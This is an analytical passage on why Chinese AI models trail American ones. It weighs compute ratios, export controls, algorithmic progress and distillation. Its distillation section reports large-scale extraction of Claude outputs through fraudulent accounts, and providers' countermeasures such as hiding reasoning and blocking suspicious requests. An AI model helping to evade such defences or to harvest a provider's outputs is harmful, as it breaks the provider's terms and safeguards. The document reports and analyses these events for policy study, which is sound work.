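If r is 16 and training compute grows fivefold a year, China trails in compute by about 21 months. Its models would trail by the same amount if its developers used algorithms from 21 months ago, but they can use today's. If better algorithms make compute three times as effective each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the lag in models falls to 12 months. IFP's own estimate, based on how capabilities have scaled with compute in the past, is 13 months.

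The formula also works backwards:

effective ratio = 15^(6.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 4.3

A lag of 6.5 months is what a fourfold advantage would produce, so Chinese developers seem to have made up for a factor of almost four. The result depends heavily on both inputs:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag if the ratio is 4 | Ratio 6 | Ratio 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× (compute only) | 10 months | 13 | 21 |
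| 7.5× (compute 2.5×, algorithms 3×) | 8 | 11 | 17 |
| 15× (compute 5×, algorithms 3×) | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 30× (compute 5×, algorithms 6×) | 5 | 6 | 10 |

Slower growth makes the lag longer at the same ratio, because American developers took more time to cover the same distance. The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Capability depends only on effective compute.
- Developers in both countries put the same share of their compute into their best models.
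- Growth has been steady, and the ratio has stayed the same for long enough that today's models reflect it.
- Neither country's developers get anything from the other's models.

The last assumption is false. The 16-fold ratio is also less certain than it looks, because sources describe it differently. ServerNews describes it as an advantage in training compute, ChinaTalk describes it as one in the leading developers' access to AI compute, and *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, applies it to the two countries as a whole. The estimates in earlier sections imply a much smaller national ratio. Five American companies owned about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies could use 2 to 3 million, so the ratio was between 5 and 7 to 1. A sixfold advantage predicts a lag of eight months, which leaves hardly any shortfall to explain.

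A single developer trains each frontier model, though, so if the figure of 16 is right, comparing leading developers is better than comparing countries. China's compute is spread over several companies, and none can use all of it.

The gap can also be checked in ECI points. Sixteen times the training compute is four doublings, which corresponds to about 11 points (range 8 to 13) at the slope estimated from Llama models. The gap between open and closed models in early 2026 averaged 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). This is at the bottom of the predicted range, so compute alone could account for it. The case for a large shortfall therefore depends on measuring the gap in months and on an uncertain growth rate.

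Individual models fit the prediction worse. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10^24, which is again a ratio of 16. GPT-5 scored only 5 points higher, though it came out three months earlier. xAI's Grok 4 took about 120 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored 2.4 points higher. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for both American models speculative. Grok 4 also scored below GPT-5 despite using almost eight times as much compute, so mismatches between compute and score occur within one country too.

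Two models released in the summer of 2025 allow a fairer comparison because each took just under 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. One was OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and the other was a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3. In the same edition of the data, the Chinese model scored 5.6 points higher, which suggests that Alibaba had better methods or data, or had tuned its model more closely to the tests.

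### How much does distillation help?

In her testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) defines distillation as prompting one model to produce outputs that can train another. Distillation matters more now that models learn much of what they can do through reinforcement learning, because a frontier model may need many attempts to find a good solution that a follower can then get with one prompt.

American developers now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The article also reports that DeepSeek used distillation to raise a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, by training it on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model.

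Anthropic has published the largest cases of distillation. In February 2026 it disclosed that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had exchanged 16 million messages with Claude, according to AI CERTs. ChinaTalk attributes 13 million of those messages to MiniMax, which concentrated on agentic coding. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected over 180 million messages in five months, including 151 million collected by Alibaba. That month, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressive and malicious distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The Chinese government rejects the accusation.

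The volume is large enough to matter. Even the February total is 20 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, although one coding task can take dozens of messages, so the number of complete examples is smaller. Besides reducing the chips needed for training, distillation saves the chips needed to generate the training data, because the American company's hardware does that. CNAS (2026) adds that once one Chinese developer releases a model trained on the data, others can distil from that model freely.

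IFP estimates that distillation gains Chinese developers about 6.5 months, half of the lead that compute should give American developers. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese developers four times as many chips, which agrees with the formula. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a research group in Washington, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

These estimates are uncertain. ChinaTalk points out that IFP had little evidence to calibrate its figure and relied on experiments like the one above. Teaching a small model what a larger one already knows is easier than bringing a large model close to the frontier. IFP's numbers also fit together suspiciously well. Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 gives exactly the observed lag, which leaves no room for the effects of published research, leaked ideas or benchmarks that overstate ability, though all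 of these surely contribute something.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looked at what the companies in Anthropic's February report had used Claude for, and judged the effect "very mixed". Much distillation is routine work that several models can do, such as cleaning up existing data. But nobody outside these companies knows how much of their use of Claude Anthropic failed to detect.

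If Tveit Ihle's private tests are the better measure, the estimate for distillation looks too high. A lag of eight to ten months, plus two for unreleased American models, is 10 to 12 months. That is nearly what compute alone predicts, so distillation could be shortening the lag by only a month or two. It may also be that distillation mostly raises scores on public tests, in which case both readings are partly right.

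Anthropic and OpenAI have started to hide their models' full reasoning and block suspicious requests, which is close to an experiment on how much distillation helps Chinese models. ChinaTalk reports that, according to Anthropic's early evidence, the data distillers collect has fallen by 90–99%, and that testers working for OpenAI recovered hidden reasoning in under 1% of attempts, down from 54%. If distillation is worth half the predicted lead and these defences hold, Chinese models should fall several months further behind during 2027. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences. The defences also protect reasoning better than they protect code, because a customer who uses Claude to write software still sees every file it edits and every test it runs.

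### What else could close the gap?

Many improvements reach Chinese developers without any distillation. Epoch AI lists three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up: find better methods sooner than richer rivals, copy their methods, or use their models. The first works only if the rivals don't adopt the new methods themselves, since a method that everyone uses improves both countries' models and leaves the ratio unchanged.

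DeepSeek has invented useful methods, including a way to store less data in memory while a model writes. It published them, so American developers can use them too. ChinaTalk, following Epoch AI's Anson Ho, sees little reason to expect developers with few chips to make more discoveries than developers with more chips, who can run more experiments.

Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (July 2025) gives the best evidence for the opposite view. It lists 36 improvements used to train Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute went into developing each one. About half would still have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap on total compute equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. By that standard, every Chinese developer has more than enough chips to do original research.

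But counting improvements treats them all as equally valuable. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gain in efficiency to very few changes, whose benefit grows with scale, and a researcher with eight chips can't measure that benefit. Barnett also found that the compute used to develop the more compute-intensive improvements doubled each year, and his list covers only pre-training. Reinforcement learning, where much recent progress has come from, may need larger experiments. Barnett's study makes it plausible that Chinese developers keep up in algorithms, but it doesn't show that they are ahead, as they would need to be to close the gap.

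Developers can also save money by waiting. They buy datasets and reinforcement learning environments from outside suppliers, who often sell the same products more widely and for much less a few months later. In ChinaTalk's hypothetical example of two identical developers, the one that waits pays a tenth of the price, gets the same training results and can spend the savings on something else. Ideas also spread between developers through rumours, research papers and former employees, and they can be stolen.

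The way American developers use their chips explains less than one might expect. If they spend half of their compute on serving users, as OpenAI did in 2025, and Chinese developers spend only 30%, the ratio for research and training is:

16 × 0.5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 11

The predicted lag drops from 12 months to 11. Even if Chinese developers served no users, the ratio would be eight and the lag nine months. If IFP's figure refers to training compute, as ServerNews reports, it already reflects the difference.

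Chinese developers seem to save compute on serving users. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that the chip shortage hurt most after training, causing slow answers, usage limits and dropped connections. Moonshot acknowledged complaints about Kimi K2's speed within days of its launch. Giving the models away helps, because foreign companies with more chips can then run them. Comparing countries' best models doesn't measure this effect of having less compute.

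### Did the lag grow along with the compute gap?

If compute decided the lead, Chinese models should have fallen further behind American ones in recent years. Epoch AI's count, based on customs data, shows the American share of the world's new AI compute rising from a little over 60% in 2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's output stayed at about a twentieth of Nvidia's. The American advantage in compute has therefore probably grown, but it is unclear by how much, because nobody has published a yearly series for the ratio of compute available to users in the two countries.

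Measured in months, China's lag behind American models shrank even as its relative supply of chips got worse. The lag was 14 months in May 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at six to ten months for most of 2025 and at four to seven by mid-2026.

The gap seems to have grown in ECI points. The frontier hardly moved in the year after GPT-4, so when a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024, the best American models were only about 4 points above it. In early 2026 the gap between open and closed models was 8 points. At 2.8 points per doubling of training compute, the first gap corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in compute and the second to a factor of seven. The lag in months fell because American models were improving several times as fast as before, so each month of lag corresponded to more points.

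This fits the idea that compute matters, but the evidence is weak. GPT-4's 90% interval is 12 points wide, more than either gap. The later figure compares open models with closed ones, rather than China with the United States. The chips also take at least half a year to affect a released model, and in 2024 Chinese developers were still training on Nvidia chips they had bought before the rules tightened in October 2023.

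The standings changed quickly in the second half of 2026. In July, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world. By September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released stronger models. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch AI estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that the lag would grow to as much as nine months. At that time, the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model scored 47. However, the company had recently changed its tests, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the new ones.

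### Do export controls slow Chinese models?

Anthropic makes the strongest claim for compute. It argues that a lack of chips is what limits Chinese developers, that they have stayed close only through distillation and loopholes in the export rules, and that ending both could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with these developers and would profit from the policies it recommends, but the formula also gives a 12-month lead for a 16-fold advantage without distillation. A 24-month lead would require a 225-fold advantage at the same rate of growth.

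*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, reaches a similar conclusion if AI begins to speed up its own development within a few years. In that case, the paper argues, the country with the most chips at the time wins, and strict sanctions could keep China from making its own chips until the late 2030s. If progress is slower and this happens in the 2030s, the group agrees that China will be in a strong position.

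In 2025 Lennart Heim of RAND, an American think tank, argued instead that China might well match the best American models and still be at a disadvantage, because the country with more compute can run more copies of a model for more users. On this view, China's lag in model capabilities is the wrong measure of the export controls' effect, and Moonshot's slow service is better evidence than its benchmark scores.

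Chinese companies say the newest chip controls are hurting them. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow down and updates would come later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects his company's shortage of computing power to get worse over the next two years. Executives have some reason to blame Washington for delays, but telling investors about delays risks losing their confidence.

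How much would it matter if Chinese developers lost all the chips they rent abroad? By ChinaTalk's estimate, they would lose a third of their compute for advanced training, which would raise the American advantage by half, from 16-fold to 24-fold:

ln(1.5) ÷ ln(15) = 0.15 years

The lag would grow by less than two months. The effect increases with time because Chinese companies had planned to rent much more. ChinaTalk's model implies that by the end of 2028, each 10% of rented compute that the new rule stops will delay China's compute supply by a little over a month. ChinaTalk expects the effect on models to be smaller.

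Opponents of the controls cite the results so far. Nvidia's Jensen Huang claims that China is "nanoseconds behind", and after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, he and many others declared that the controls had failed. Huang's company sells the chips, so he has a clear interest in the debate, as Anthropic does. A short lag is also weak evidence for his view because Chinese developers trained many of these models on American chips that they had bought, smuggled or rented.

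The more serious objection is that, in the long run, export controls push China to build its own supply. According to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, after an earlier attempt to train a model on them failed. If V5 succeeds, Chinese chips can support frontier training, although Huawei would still be far from making enough of them. Chan told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers care less about building the most capable model than about using AI throughout industry and government. A country with that goal may accept a lag of several months.

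The two sides also disagree about what would happen if American developers slowed down. If Chinese progress came entirely from China's own compute, each month of American delay would cut the lag by a month. If much of it depends on new American models, Chinese progress would soon slow too. ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American companies waited six months longer to release their models. Chinese developers would lose six months of new models to learn from, so the balance might hardly change.

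ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to share this reasoning. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he banned the company's AI lab from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as arguing that distillation could keep narrowing the gap with Claude but would rarely let ByteDance overtake it.

### What can two countries prove?

China is 21 months behind the United States in compute, but its models are much less far behind than that. Compute still matters, though, since Epoch AI's analysis through late 2025 found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States.

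Comparing the two countries can't show how much of the American lead in models is due to compute, because the United States has other advantages that would also produce a lead. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and revenue buys researchers, data and time as well as chips. American companies also started earlier. The American advantage in talent is probably smaller, since more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and a growing number stay there. No statistical method can separate these causes when there is only one pair of countries and one history to study.

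Comparing companies gives better evidence than comparing countries, because the changes of late 2026 affect each company differently. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have small reserves. If compute matters more than distillation, the second group should lose ground to the first during 2027. If distillation matters more, Anthropic's defences should hurt Alibaba despite its chips, and ByteDance should lose less because it had already stopped distilling. The test will be imperfect because most of these companies publish their models, so each can learn from the others.
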